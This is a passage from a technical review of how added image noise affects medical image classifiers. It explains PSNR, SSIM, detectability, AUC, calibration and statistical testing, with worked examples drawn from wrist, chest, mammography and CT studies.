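| Study and noise | Levels | SD, in grey steps out of 255 | PSNR, dB |
|---|---|---|---|
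| Lin and colleagues, Gaussian | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 48.1, 42.1, 38.6, 36.1, 34.2, 32.6 |
| *Evaluating the Impact of Radiographic Noise on Chest X-ray Semantic Segmentation*, quantum | 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 (1,000 down to 10 photons) | 5.7, 11.4, 22.8, 34.2, 45.6, 57.0 | 33.0, 27.0, 21.0, 17.4, 14.9, 13.0 |
| Mansur and colleagues, Gaussian | σ = 0.05, 0.15, 0.30, 0.50 | 12.8, 38.3, 76.5, 127.5 | 26.0, 16.5, 10.5, 6.0 |
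| *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Gaussian | mild, moderate, strong | 25.5, 76.5, 127.5 | 20.0, 10.5, 6.0 |
| *Evaluating the Impact of Radiographic Noise on Chest X-ray Semantic Segmentation*, electronic | 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 25.5, 51, 102, 153, 204, 255 | 20.0, 14.0, 8.0, 4.4, 1.9, 0.0 |

The weakest electronic noise in the chest study has a standard deviation of 25.5 grey steps, about four times that of the strongest noise in the wrist study. Because the two Gaussian ranges don't overlap, the studies can reach different conclusions about how well classifiers tolerate noise without contradicting each other. The chest study's own two severity scales don't match either. At severity 10, its electronic noise is 4.5 times as strong as its quantum noise at mid-grey, and electronic severity 2 is closest in strength to quantum severity 9. Comparing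 the two kinds of noise at equal severity therefore mostly compares different amounts of noise.

At the bottom of the table, the calculated values overstate the damage in the saved file because the software clips pixels to the grey range. Clipping limits the error in a mid-grey pixel to half that range, so with σ = 1, such pixels would have a measured PSNR of about 7 dB instead of the calculated 0 dB.

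PSNR also depends on the value researchers choose for MAX. *Spatio-Temporal Positron Emission Tomography Reconstruction with Attenuation and Motion Correction* uses 500, for example. A 12-bit radiograph can hold values up to 4,095. If its brightest pixel is 2,000, setting MAX to 4,095 instead of 2,000 raises PSNR by about 6 dB without changing the image. A difference of a few decibels between papers may therefore reflect only the choice of MAX.

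### SSIM

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images and averages the results. For a window x in the original and the same window y in the altered image,

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)].

Here μ is the mean brightness of a window, σ² its variance, and σₓᵧ the covariance of the two windows, which is high when they get brighter and darker in the same places. The small constants c₁ and c₂ keep the fraction stable when the other terms are close to zero. Identical images score 1.

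Random noise leaves the mean and the covariance roughly as they were and adds its own variance to y. If v is the variance of the original window, the formula reduces to about

SSIM = (2v + c₂) / (2v + σ² + c₂).

The usual value of c₂ for 8-bit images is 58.5. Noise with an SD of 5 then gives an SSIM of 0.70 in a perfectly flat window, but 0.91 in a window where the anatomy itself varies with an SD of 10. The same noise therefore lowers SSIM more in smooth images than in detailed ones. In the wrist study, noise with an SD of 5 gave an average SSIM of 0.84, and the average fell from 0.99 at the weakest noise to 0.79 at the strongest. PSNR is a better common scale because it depends only on σ when the noise is Gaussian.

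### What shrinking the image does to noise

The values in the table apply to the image size the researcher used when adding the noise. If software then shrinks the image by averaging each block of k × k pixels into one, independent errors partly cancel, and the noise SD falls from σ to σ/k. The sum of k² independent errors has variance k²σ², and dividing the sum by k² divides its variance by k⁴, which leaves σ²/k².

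Shrinking an image eightfold in each dimension, for example from 2,048 pixels wide to 256, averages 64 old pixels into each new one. White noise with an SD of 6 falls to 0.75, and PSNR rises by 18 dB, from 32.6 to 50.6. This reduction would make the strongest noise in the wrist study weaker than the study's weakest noise was before it.

Averaging reduces correlated noise less than independent noise. Here the SD would fall only to 1.5 if the pixels varied together in 2 × 2 blocks, and to 3 with 4 × 4 blocks. The result also depends on the resizing method, since software that keeps every eighth pixel in each direction does no averaging and leaves the SD at 6.

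Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, proved a more general form of this rule for resizing that smooths the image first. Shrinking an image from 384 to 224 pixels on a side cuts the noise variance to about 34% of its original value, a reduction of 4.7 dB. They also compared networks trained the same way at the two sizes. In one pair, the 384-pixel network was better on clean photographs (81.1% correct against 79.2%) but worse on noisy ones (60.2% against 62.2%).

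To compare noise levels between studies, readers therefore need to know whether each study added the noise before or after resizing the image. Lin and colleagues cropped the bone, resized it to 240 × 240 pixels and then added the noise, so all of it reached the classifier. Adding the same noise to an image eight times as wide and then shrinking it would be a much weaker test. Matching an SD of 6 at the classifier's input would then require a starting SD of 48.

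### How much noise reached the classifiers in the dose-reduction study

Erenstein and colleagues added simulated noise at full resolution and then shrank the images. For a 75% dose cut, PSNR rose from 46.1 dB at full resolution to 62.7 dB at 254 × 305 pixels and 64.9 dB at 127 × 152. For a 50% cut, it rose from 55.7 dB to 73.8 and 77.6 dB at the same sizes. These measurements come from only four radiographs, but resizing changed PSNR far more than it varied between radiographs.

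A PSNR of 62.7 dB corresponds to a typical error of about a fifth of one grey step out of 255. The mildest noise in the wrist study is about five times as strong. Erenstein and colleagues preserved this small error only because they gave their networks 16-bit images, since rounding to 8 bits would have removed most of it. AUC barely moved in their study, but the noise at the network's input was very weak, so the result doesn't show that the classifiers would tolerate stronger noise there. The result is still relevant to hospitals, whose software may shrink images in the same way.

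The two network sizes differ by a factor of two, so if the noise were white, the second reduction should have raised PSNR by 6 dB. It raised PSNR by only 2.2 dB for the 75% cut and 3.8 dB for the 50% cut, so part of the difference between the images must have been coarser than white noise. One possible cause is the step that restores the original range of greys, which could leave slight shifts in brightness over large areas. These shifts would also lower PSNR.

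The dose labels are also approximate. For the 50% and 75% dose cuts, real exposures of the phantom gave 53.1 and 50.0 dB, while the simulation gave 55.7 and 46.1 dB. By this measure, the simulated 50% cut was too mild and the 75% cut too harsh. After the software restores the brightness, photon statistics predict that a 75% cut should add three times as much noise variance as a 50% cut, a difference of 4.8 dB, but the simulated difference was 9.6 dB. The small effect on AUC is therefore unlikely to be due to the 75% simulation being too mild at full resolution.

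### Equal PSNR, different accuracy

PSNR works reasonably well for comparing amounts of one kind of noise at one image size, but it is much less reliable for comparing different kinds of damage. In the wrist study, shrinking the whole radiograph to 400 pixels wide and slightly enhancing local contrast both gave a PSNR of about 27.5 dB, but the classifier was right on 72% of the shrunken images and 89% of the enhanced ones. Shrinking destroyed fine detail, while contrast enhancement changed many pixel values but left most of the fracture lines usable.

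Noise can show the same discrepancy. The wrist classifier takes three colour channels, and Lin and colleagues added either one noise pattern to all three or a separate pattern to each. Separate patterns did less harm, although PSNR was the same. They suggest that the network was more resilient to colour changes. A simpler explanation is that the network averages the channels, which would reduce independent noise by a factor of √3 if it weights them about equally. Separate patterns with an SD of 4 would then act like a shared pattern with an SD of 2.3. Accuracy was 88.9% with separate patterns at an SD of 4, close to the 89.1% with a shared pattern at an SD of 2.

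Some evidence supports PSNR and SSIM as predictors of accuracy. Lin and colleagues pooled 18,560 degraded images, sorted them into 25 groups by SSIM, and found that accuracy rose almost linearly with both measures. However, each group mixed several kinds of damage, which averages out the differences between them, and the pool excluded the contrast-enhanced images. The result therefore supports a general trend, but not predictions for any particular kind of damage.

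Neither measure takes account of where the lesion is, which is a more basic problem. Suppose a 240 × 240 image contains a faint lesion of 10 × 10 pixels that is 10 grey steps brighter than its surroundings. Erasing it completely changes 100 of the 57,600 pixels by 10 steps each, so the MSE is 100 × 10² / 57,600, or 0.174. The PSNR is then 55.7 dB, and the SSIM is about 0.99 or higher. By PSNR, the image without the lesion is closer to the original than an image with the faintest noise in the wrist study (48.1 dB), even though the lesion would still be obvious in the noisy image.

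Lu, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) say in *Observer-usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric* that PSNR and SSIM do not consistently reflect how useful an image is for clinical decisions. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that such metrics, people's impressions of quality and tests on a diagnostic task do not always agree.

### Detectability

The detectability index, d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well an observer could tell images with a particular lesion from images without it. Suppose the observer knows exactly what the lesion and the background look like, and the noise is white with standard deviation σ. If the lesion changes pixel i by sᵢ, the best strategy is to multiply each pixel by sᵢ and add up the results. The lesion raises this total by Σsᵢ² on average, while noise makes it vary with a standard deviation of σ√(Σsᵢ²). Dividing the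 first by the second gives

d′ = √(Σsᵢ²) / σ.

For a uniform lesion with contrast c that covers A pixels, the detectability index d′ is c√A / σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel and the noise is independent between pixels. If the observer adds up the pixel values over the lesion area and these totals follow a Gaussian distribution, the observer's AUC is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

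A lesion of 25 pixels with a contrast of 2 grey steps has a d′ of 1.67 and an AUC of 0.88 when the noise has an SD of 6. At an SD of 25.5, the mildest electronic noise in the chest study, d′ falls to 0.39 and AUC to 0.61. A lesion of 400 pixels with the same contrast would still have an AUC of 0.87 in that noise. The PSNR at an SD of 25.5 is 20 dB for both lesions, even though the smaller one has almost disappeared and the larger one is still fairly easy to detect.

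Shrinking an image by averaging its pixels raises PSNR but doesn't make a lesion any easier for this ideal observer to find. Reducing the width and height eightfold divides the number of pixels by 64 and the noise by 8. For a large uniform lesion, d′ stays the same even though PSNR rises by 18 dB. For a fracture line one pixel wide, averaging also weakens the contrast, and d′ falls by a factor of about 2.8. Noise with the same SD per pixel is a weaker test when researchers add it before shrinking the image than after, because it represents less noise over a given area of the body. For the large lesion, d′ is eight times lower when they add the noise after an eightfold reduction.

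Correlated noise needs a more general formula. Poludniowski, Titternes and Thor (2025), in *A practical approach to the spatial‐domain calculation of nonprewhitening model observers*, give one for an observer that uses the same weights but cannot undo the correlation:

d′² = (sᵀs)² / (sᵀKs),

where s lists the lesion's effect on every pixel and K is the covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. White noise gives the simpler formula again. If the noise varies together in 2 × 2 blocks, d′ for a large lesion is half its white-noise value, although σ and PSNR are the same.

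Poludniowski and colleagues measured d′ directly by repeatedly scanning a phantom with small cavities filled with contrast agent. The result agreed closely with the usual calculation from the noise power spectrum when the CT software used no iterative noise reduction. With strong iterative processing or neural-network reconstruction, the calculation gave a higher d′ than the direct measurement.

A classifier may miss a lesion even when d′ is high, because it has to recognise lesions of unknown size and position among ribs and blood vessels, and it may make poor use of the information in the image. Lu and colleagues propose V-information, which measures how much a specified family of classifiers could learn about the diagnosis from an image. In their simulated magnetic resonance images, V-information generally rose and fell with AUC, and it still responded to changes in the images when AUC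 was close to its maximum.

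## How accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and AUC respond to noise

Noise can make a classifier worse in two ways. It can shift the scores of diseased and healthy patients up or down together, so that a threshold chosen on clean images is no longer right. It can also make the two groups' scores overlap more, so that no threshold separates them as well as before. A hospital can correct for the shift by moving the threshold, but not for the added overlap. AUC responds only to the overlap, while sensitivity, specificity and accuracy respond to both.

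### A worked example

Suppose a classifier's raw scores, before the sigmoid maps them to values between 0 and 1, are normally distributed with a standard deviation (SD) of 1 in each group. The mean is 0 for healthy patients and 2 for diseased ones, and the hospital flags every score above 1. The threshold is one SD above the healthy mean and one SD below the diseased mean, so sensitivity and specificity are both 0.841. The means are 2 SDs apart, so AUC is Φ(2/√2), or 0.921, by the same formula as for the detectability index.

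The table shows what happens to this classifier under three effects of noise.

| Effect of noise | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy, 10% diseased | Accuracy, 50% diseased |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (means 0 and 2) | 0.921 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| Every score rises by 1 (means 1 and 3) | 0.921 | 0.977 | 0.500 | 0.548 | 0.739 |
| Every score falls by 1 (means −1 and 1) | 0.921 | 0.500 | 0.977 | 0.930 | 0.739 |
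| Means move closer (0 and 1) | 0.760 | 0.500 | 0.841 | 0.807 | 0.671 |

When every score rises by 1, each diseased patient still outranks the same healthy patients, so AUC stays the same. But half of the healthy patients now score above the threshold, so specificity falls to 0.5. Raising the threshold to 2 restores both sensitivity and specificity to 0.841.

When the means move closer, no threshold can restore both sensitivity and specificity. A threshold of 0.5 gives 0.691 for each. Getting sensitivity back to 0.841 requires a threshold of 0, which flags half the healthy patients.

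When disease is uncommon, accuracy is a poor guide to how serious these failures are. At 10% prevalence, accuracy is 0.548 after the upward shift and 0.807 after the loss of separation, although a new threshold would completely repair the upward shift. The downward shift raises accuracy to 0.930 while the classifier misses half the diseased patients. Sensitivity alone is no better, because it is 0.5 after both the downward shift and the loss of separation.

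Noise can also make the two groups' scores overlap more by spreading them out. If noise adds an independent random error with an SD of 1 to every score, the means stay at 0 and 2 but the SD of each group grows to √2. AUC falls to 0.841, and sensitivity and specificity both fall to 0.760. Real noise can shift the scores, pull the means together and widen the spread at the same time.

### The same AUC at a different operating point

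The example illustrates a general rule from *The curious case of the test set AUROC* (Roberts, Hazan and colleagues, 2023): any transformation that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the curve of sensitivity against false alarms unchanged. Two sets of scores can therefore have the same AUC but very different distributions. Roberts and colleagues also object to papers that pick the best threshold on the test data, because a hospital has to fix its threshold before it sees the patients.

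Mammography offers a clear example, though the cause is a change of machine, not added noise. *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system for breast cancer* (2023) compared one program on two manufacturers' equipment at the same threshold. Sensitivity was 90.1% and 81.8%, respectively, specificity was 86.4% and 89.7%, and AUC was 0.93 and 0.92.

In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern on new mammography scanners and corrected it without knowing which women had cancer. Their method stretches and shifts the scores from the new scanner until their distribution matches that of the original scanner. On one scanner this raised Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, from 0.295 to 0.651. On two others the index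 barely changed, because one measure had risen as the other fell, but the correction largely restored the intended balance between them. About 250 unlabelled cases were enough. The method assumes that both scanners see a similar mix of patients, and because it keeps the scores in the same order, it cannot recover lost separation between the scores of women with and without cancer.

A shift in scores is harder to distinguish from a loss of separation when few patients have the disease. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran one commercial program on 22,673 screening mammograms from three types of machine. The median score was 3 on the Philips machine, 10 on the Siemens and 8 on the GE. With a common threshold, the Philips machine had a sensitivity of 65.7%, against 90.5% on each of the others, and a specificity of 95.4%,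 against about 77%, as expected if its scores were shifted downward. Lowering the threshold for the Philips machine raised its sensitivity to 77.1% and reduced its specificity to 92.0%. Blum and colleagues still call its performance poor, which suggests that separation was worse too. The evidence for that is thin, because only 35 women examined on the machine had cancer, and the 95% interval for the new sensitivity runs from 59.9% to 89.6%.

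In an extreme case, Ghosal, Ghosal and Lou (2026), in *Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of Ischemic Core/Penumbra—Bearing NCCT Slice Classification*, added simulated Poisson noise at five strengths to head CT slices and asked an existing classifier which slices contained stroke damage. AUC was between 0.92 and 0.94 at the four milder strengths. But at the preset threshold of 0.5, sensitivity never exceeded 12.8%, because nearly all the classifier's scores were far too low. Noise cannot be the whole explanation, since the threshold failed at every strength and there is no record of the classifier's training data.

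Ghosal and colleagues then chose new thresholds on ten other patients, aiming for a sensitivity of at least 90%. On the test patients, these thresholds correctly classified at least 97.9% of damaged slices but only 5% to 37% of undamaged ones. A high AUC means that some threshold would work well on the test images, but it may not be possible to find that threshold beforehand.

A hospital can detect some shifts before it knows the diagnoses by tracking the share of patients the classifier flags. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a similar check, in which staff set the threshold from past data and reviewed it after two weeks using the recall rate. In the worked example, where 10% of patients have the disease, the upward shift raises the flagged share from 23% to 55%, which is easy to notice. The loss of separation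 lowers it only to 19%, even though the classifier then misses half of the patients with the disease.

### What noise did to a wrist-fracture classifier

Lin and colleagues report a noise sweep in enough detail to check for both failures. They took a network already trained to detect scaphoid fractures, trained it further on 5,286 clean radiographs, and tested it on 640 others at a fixed threshold of 0.5. The test set had 295 images with a fracture and 345 without, a prevalence of 46%.

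The counts and specificities in the table were calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall that Lin and colleagues published. Standard deviations (SDs) are in grey levels. "Grey" noise is the same in all three colour channels, and "colour" noise differs between them.

| Test images | Fractures flagged, of 295 | Healthy bones flagged, of 345 | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
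| Clean | 269 | 25 | 92.0% | 91.5% | 91.2% | 92.8% |
| Grey noise, SD 1 | 261 | 23 | 91.1% | 91.9% | 88.5% | 93.3% |
| Grey noise, SD 2 | 259 | 34 | 89.1% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 90.1% |
| Grey noise, SD 3 | 259 | 48 | 86.9% | 84.4% | 87.8% | 86.1% |
| Grey noise, SD 4 | 259 | 65 | 84.2% | 79.9% | 87.8% | 81.2% |
| Grey noise, SD 5 | 260 | 82 | 81.7% | 76.0% | 88.1% | 76.2% |
| Grey noise, SD 6 | 260 | 110 | 77.3% | 70.3% | 88.1% | 68.1% |
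| Colour noise, SD 6 | 258 | 77 | 82.2% | 77.0% | 87.5% | 77.7% |
| Strongest contrast enhancement | 159 | 11 | 77.0% | 93.5% | 53.9% | 96.8% |

Almost all the errors added by noise were false alarms. Under the strongest grey noise, the network missed 9 more fractures than on clean images and flagged 85 more healthy bones as fractured. Recall fell slightly, mostly at the weakest noise, then stayed steady while precision kept falling. False alarms may have increased because noise produces short light and dark streaks, which a network trained on clean images could mistake for fracture lines.

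Contrast enhancement had the opposite effect. Lin and colleagues used contrast-limited adaptive histogram equalisation (CLAHE), which stretches the range of greys in each small tile of the image, up to a set limit. At the highest limit, accuracy was 77.0%, almost the same as under the strongest noise, but the network missed 136 of the 295 fractures and raised only 11 false alarms. They suggest that the processing obscures contrast along the fracture line.

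Accuracy and precision depend strongly on prevalence. If only 10% of patients had a fracture and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, accuracy would be 92.6% on clean images and 92.5% on the contrast-enhanced ones, a difference too small to reveal the missed fractures. Under the strongest noise, precision would be about 23% instead of 70%. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) found across 30 medical image tasks that a change in prevalence can disrupt common performance measures, calibration and the choice of threshold.

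Lin and colleagues describe the network as clinically robust at detecting fractures, at the cost of more false positives. Steady recall is weak support for that, because a program that flagged every image would have a recall of 100%. What matters is whether the false alarms came from a shift that a higher threshold could undo. Lin and colleagues published no AUC, but a rough estimate is possible if the scores in each group follow normal distributions with equal spread. The distance between the two means, in SDs, is then

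d = Φ⁻¹(sensitivity) + Φ⁻¹(specificity),

which in the worked example is 1 + 1 = 2. For the clean wrist images it is 1.35 + 1.46 = 2.81, which implies an AUC of about 0.98. For the strongest grey noise it is 1.18 + 0.47 = 1.65, and the implied AUC is about 0.88.

By this estimate, noise moved the healthy scores about one SD towards the threshold but hardly moved the fracture scores, so the groups became less separated even though sensitivity hardly changed. A new threshold that balanced the two kinds of error would give a sensitivity and specificity of about 80% each, only slightly better than the network's existing accuracy of 77.3%. For the strongest contrast enhancement, d is 1.95, the implied AUC is 0.92, and a new threshold would give about 84% for both measures. A new threshold would therefore probably help more after contrast enhancement than after noise, although accuracy is nearly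 equal for the two.

At the same PSNR, colour noise did less harm than grey noise mainly because it caused fewer false alarms (77 against 110 at an SD of 6). Averaging across the channels accounted well for the results at an SD of 4, but less well at an SD of 6. It would make colour noise with an SD of 6 equivalent to grey noise with an SD of about 3.5, which would give an accuracy of between 84% and 87%, judging from the table, but the actual accuracy was 82.2%.

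Noise can lower sensitivity more than specificity. When *Quantum-SpinalNet* (2026) tested a mammogram classifier with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.10, sensitivity fell from 94.1% to 90.9% and specificity from 92.7% to 91.6%. Whether noise mainly causes missed cases or false alarms depends on the features the network uses to detect disease, so the result from wrist fractures cannot be used to predict the effect on other tasks.

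### Calibration

Some hospitals use a classifier's score as a probability, for instance to decide which patients a radiologist should see first. A classifier is well calibrated if, among patients with scores near 0.8, about 80% have the disease. Noise can make a classifier poorly calibrated without changing its AUC, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) lists insensitivity to calibration among AUC's main weaknesses.

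Suppose half the patients in the worked example have the disease. On clean images, a patient with raw score x then has a probability of disease of 1/(1 + e^(−(2x − 2))), which is 88% for x = 2. If noise raises every score by 1, only half the patients with a raw score of 2 have the disease, but the program still reports 88%. Subtracting 1 from every score corrects the probabilities.

If the means move to 0 and 1, the program becomes overconfident in both directions. For x = 3 it reports 98% when the true probability is 92%, and for x = 0 it reports 12% when the true probability is 38%. Recalibration, which learns a new conversion from scores to probabilities using patients with known diagnoses, could correct these figures, but AUC would still be 0.760.

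Researchers often measure the problem with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort patients into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share of patients who have the disease:

ECE = Σ (number in bin / total number) × |share diseased − average score|.

If 100 of 1,000 patients fall in a bin with an average score of 0.80, and 80 of them have the disease, the bin adds nothing to the expected calibration error (ECE). If only 55 have the disease, the gap between the average score and the disease rate is 0.25, and the bin adds 0.025 to the ECE. A low ECE does not make a classifier useful. In a group where 10% of patients have the disease, a classifier that gives everyone a score of 0.1 has an ECE of zero but an AUC of 0.5. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for disease, 0 for none), worsens when either calibration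 or the separation between patients with and without the disease worsens.

Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *CRS-Bench*, measured losses in both ranking and calibration for 15 pretrained networks on skin, eye and chest images. They applied blur, compression, reduced contrast, cropping and Rician noise (the kind found in magnetic resonance images). On the skin images, two networks still ranked cases well, but their expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 0.113 and 0.094. Calibration was more stable on chest radiographs, where ECE rose by at most 0.038.

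Across 43 combinations of network and dataset, the loss of AUC and the loss of calibration had a correlation of 0.63, so one accounts for about 40% of the variation in the other. The figures pool all five kinds of damage, so they can't show how much of the loss was due to noise alone. In six tests, recalibration reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by 54% to 77% and left AUC almost unchanged.

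### Turning a degradation curve into one number

Researchers often reduce a degradation curve, which has one point for every noise level, to a single figure to compare classifiers. The simplest is the drop in performance at a fixed noise level. In the wrist study, grey noise lowered accuracy by 5.2 percentage points at an SD of 3 and by 14.7 points at an SD of 6. Such a figure is easy to understand, but it depends entirely on the level chosen and doesn't show the shape of the curve.

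The area under the degradation curve (a different quantity from AUC), divided by the range of noise, gives the average performance over that range. For the wrist classifier, average accuracy between SDs of 0 and 6 is 86.3% for grey noise and 88.9% for colour noise. Stopping at an SD of 3 would raise the average for grey noise to 89.9%. The average also depends on how the noise levels are spaced, because equal steps of PSNR give more weight to weak noise than equal steps of SD.

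Averages can hide a severe failure at one level. *CRS-Bench* therefore combines the average relative drop in AUC with the worst one. For tests that involve only damaged images, its robustness score is

R = 1 − (average drop + worst drop) / 2.

If AUC falls by 2%, 4% and 12% under three kinds of damage, the average drop is 6%, the worst is 12% and R is 0.91. The formula counts any improvement as a drop of zero, so gains in one test cannot offset losses in another. However, like mean corruption error, a common summary measure for photographs, it combines different kinds of damage into one figure.

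Roberts and colleagues also propose integrating AUC over increasing noise, but they add the noise to the classifier's scores rather than its images. Their measure shows how far apart the two groups of scores are. Because the method doesn't alter the images, it requires no new ones, but it also can't show how noise in the pixels would change the scores.

Hospitals may find it more useful to know how much noise a classifier tolerates before it crosses a set limit. If the limit is a loss of 5 percentage points of accuracy, linear interpolation between the measured points gives a crossing at an SD of 2.9 for grey noise and 4.5 for colour noise. The result also depends on the measure used. Under grey noise, specificity crosses a limit of 85% at an SD of about 3.2, while sensitivity does not cross it within the range tested. An uneven curve may cross a limit more than once, so the whole curve should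 be reported along with the noise level at the crossing.

Flip rate is the share of predictions that change when noise is added, and it captures changes that cancel out in the other measures. If noise corrects five of a classifier's errors and causes five new ones among 100 patients, accuracy stays the same but the flip rate is 10%. In the wrist study, the weakest grey noise reduced correct predictions by only 6, but at least 10 predictions must have changed, because the network flagged 8 fewer fractures and wrongly flagged 2 fewer healthy bones as fractured. *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI* (2026) also reports that changes in CT settings altered recommendations in both directions.

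Predictions near the threshold flip most easily. When Lin and colleagues converted their wrist radiographs to 8 bits in a slightly different way, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, and the few predictions that flipped were those whose scores had been close to the threshold. Flip rate, the share of predictions that change, is easy to measure because it doesn't require diagnoses. However, it counts corrected errors and new errors alike, and it would be zero for a program that called every patient healthy.

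### Testing whether a drop is real

A noise sweep tests the same patients at every noise level, and the analysis should use that pairing. Patients who are hard to classify on clean images are usually hard to classify on noisy ones, so the clean and noisy AUCs share much of their chance variation, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

The usual method for AUC is the DeLong test, named after two of the statisticians who devised it in 1988. For each diseased patient, the test calculates the share of healthy patients with a lower score, and for each healthy patient, the share of diseased patients with a higher score. Each set of shares has a mean equal to the AUC. If S²_D and S²_H are the variances of the two sets, with m diseased and n healthy patients,

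variance of AUC ≈ S²_D/m + S²_H/n.

Comparing the same patients' shares on clean and noisy images gives the covariance of the two AUCs in the same way. Then

variance of the difference = variance (clean) + variance (noisy) − 2 × covariance.

Suppose each AUC has a standard error of 0.02 and the correlation between them is 0.8. The standard error of the difference is then 0.0126, and a drop of 0.03 has a P value of about 0.02. Ignoring the pairing would raise the standard error to 0.028 and the P value for the same drop to about 0.29.

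The equivalent test for sensitivity and specificity at a fixed threshold is McNemar's test, which Blum and colleagues used to compare thresholds. It uses only the patients whose result changed and tests whether the changes went mostly one way. In the wrist study, the network detected 9 fewer fractures under the strongest grey noise. If it missed 9 that it had previously detected and gained none, P would be 0.004. If it lost 20 and gained 11, the total would be the same but P would be 0.15. The published totals are consistent with both cases, so they don't show whether the drop in sensitivity was more than chance.

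The rise in false alarms from 25 to 110, however, is far too large to be due to chance, even if none of the original 25 were among the 110.

A confidence interval shows how large a drop might be, which a P value doesn't. Researchers commonly calculate one with the bootstrap, in which a program draws patients at random from the test group, with replacement, to form a new group of the same size, and recalculates the result. After a few thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the results forms the interval. When a patient contributes many images, the draw has to keep them together, because images of the same person aren't independent. Ghosal and colleagues had 809 CT slices but only ten test patients. At one of the milder noise levels, resampling whole patients gave a 95% interval of 0.77 to 0.95 for average precision, a summary of precision across thresholds. Treating the slices as independent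 would have given a much narrower interval.

Scores also vary slightly between random draws of noise at the same level, because each draw produces different images. Lin and colleagues made one noisy copy of each radiograph per level, so small bumps in their curves may come from the draw. Ghosal and colleagues used three draws, and *Multimodal fusion of liquid biopsy and CT enhances differential diagnosis* (2024) used 100 per level, though it added the noise to numerical features rather than pixels. Extra draws make the estimate for the patients tested more stable but can't make up for a small number of patients.

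Ghosal and colleagues averaged each slice's scores from three noise draws before calculating their main results, which removes part of the effect the experiment is meant to measure. In the worked example, a random error with an SD of 1 in every score lowers AUC from 0.921 to 0.841, but averaging three scores with independent errors would raise it to 0.890. A clinic normally has one noisy image of a patient, so the relevant figure is the average of the AUCs from the separate draws, not the AUC of the averaged scores.

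If a conclusion is about a method rather than one trained network, variation between training runs adds to the uncertainty. When Ghosal and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier five times from different random starting points, average precision ranged from 0.81 to 0.88. The mean difference between the training methods they were comparing was at most about 0.02, so a sweep with one network per method could easily have identified the wrong method as best.

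Sweeps also involve many comparisons. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 64% if noise has no effect. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which here would require P below 0.0025. This is stricter than necessary for a sweep, because results from the same patients at neighbouring noise levels tend to be correlated. It is better to name one main comparison in advance, as Ghosal and colleagues did with average precision across all five noise levels, and to treat the rest as exploratory.

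A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that noise is harmless. In the comparison of two mammography manufacturers, the AUCs differed by 0.01 with a P value of 0.48, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.05 to 0.07. The data were compatible with both no difference and a fairly large one. To show that a classifier tolerates noise, researchers have to state beforehand the largest drop they would accept and then find that the whole interval lies within that limit.

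### When AUC falls below 0.5

If noise destroys all the diagnostic information in the images, AUC falls to 0.5 but no lower. An AUC clearly below 0.5 means that the classifier tends to rank healthy patients above diseased ones. With an AUC of 0.2, it ranks a healthy patient above a diseased one 80% of the time, and reversing the ranking would give an AUC of 0.8.

Noise can reverse a ranking if it raises one group's scores more than the other's. In the worked example, if noise raised healthy scores by 2.5 and left diseased scores unchanged, the healthy mean would be 2.5, the diseased mean would be 2, and AUC would fall to 0.36. A similar shift may explain why, in *Evaluating the Impact of Radiographic Noise on Chest X-ray Semantic Segmentation*, AUC for telling pneumothorax from atelectasis fell from 0.737 to 0.382 under the strongest quantum noise.

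Chance can also produce AUC values below 0.5 in a small test. If the scores contain no information, AUC has a standard error of about 0.058 with 50 patients in each group, so a result of 0.38 would be just outside the range expected from chance. With 30 in each group, the same result would be well within that range. On unaltered scans from a second group of 52 stroke patients, the classifier in Ghosal and colleagues' study had an AUC of 0.468 (95% interval 0.394 to 0.535). Because the interval includes 0.5, this result is not evidence of a reversal.

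Even a genuine reversal has little practical use. A hospital would have to know that an image was noisy enough to reverse the ranking before it could correct for this by inverting the score. At some weaker level of noise, the same classifier would have an AUC of 0.5 and rank patients no better than chance.

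## What noise experiments on chest radiographs and CT scans found

Two 2025 studies trained neural networks on ordinary chest radiographs and tested them on copies with added noise. In *Evaluating the Impact of Radiographic Noise on Chest X-ray Semantic Segmentation*, Jiu, Nijjer and colleagues found that AUC fell by up to 0.462. Erenstein and colleagues found that it fell by at most 0.017 in any complete test set. The table compares the two designs.

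| | Jiu and colleagues | Erenstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of images | ChestX-ray14, over 100,000 radiographs | MIMIC-CXR, 227,835 radiographs |
| Task | Tell one disease from another (six pairs) | Detect one condition (seven conditions) |
| Networks | ResNet34, DenseNet and EfficientNet, with results averaged | EfficientNet-B4, one for each condition and image size |
| Noise | Quantum, 1,000/s² photons per pixel at full brightness; electronic, σ = 0.1s; severity s up to 10 | Simulated dose cuts of 50% and 75%, calibrated on a phantom |
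| AUC on clean images | 0.550 to 0.881 | 0.733 to 0.942 |
| Largest fall in AUC | 0.462 | 0.017 |

### Telling diseases apart in extreme noise

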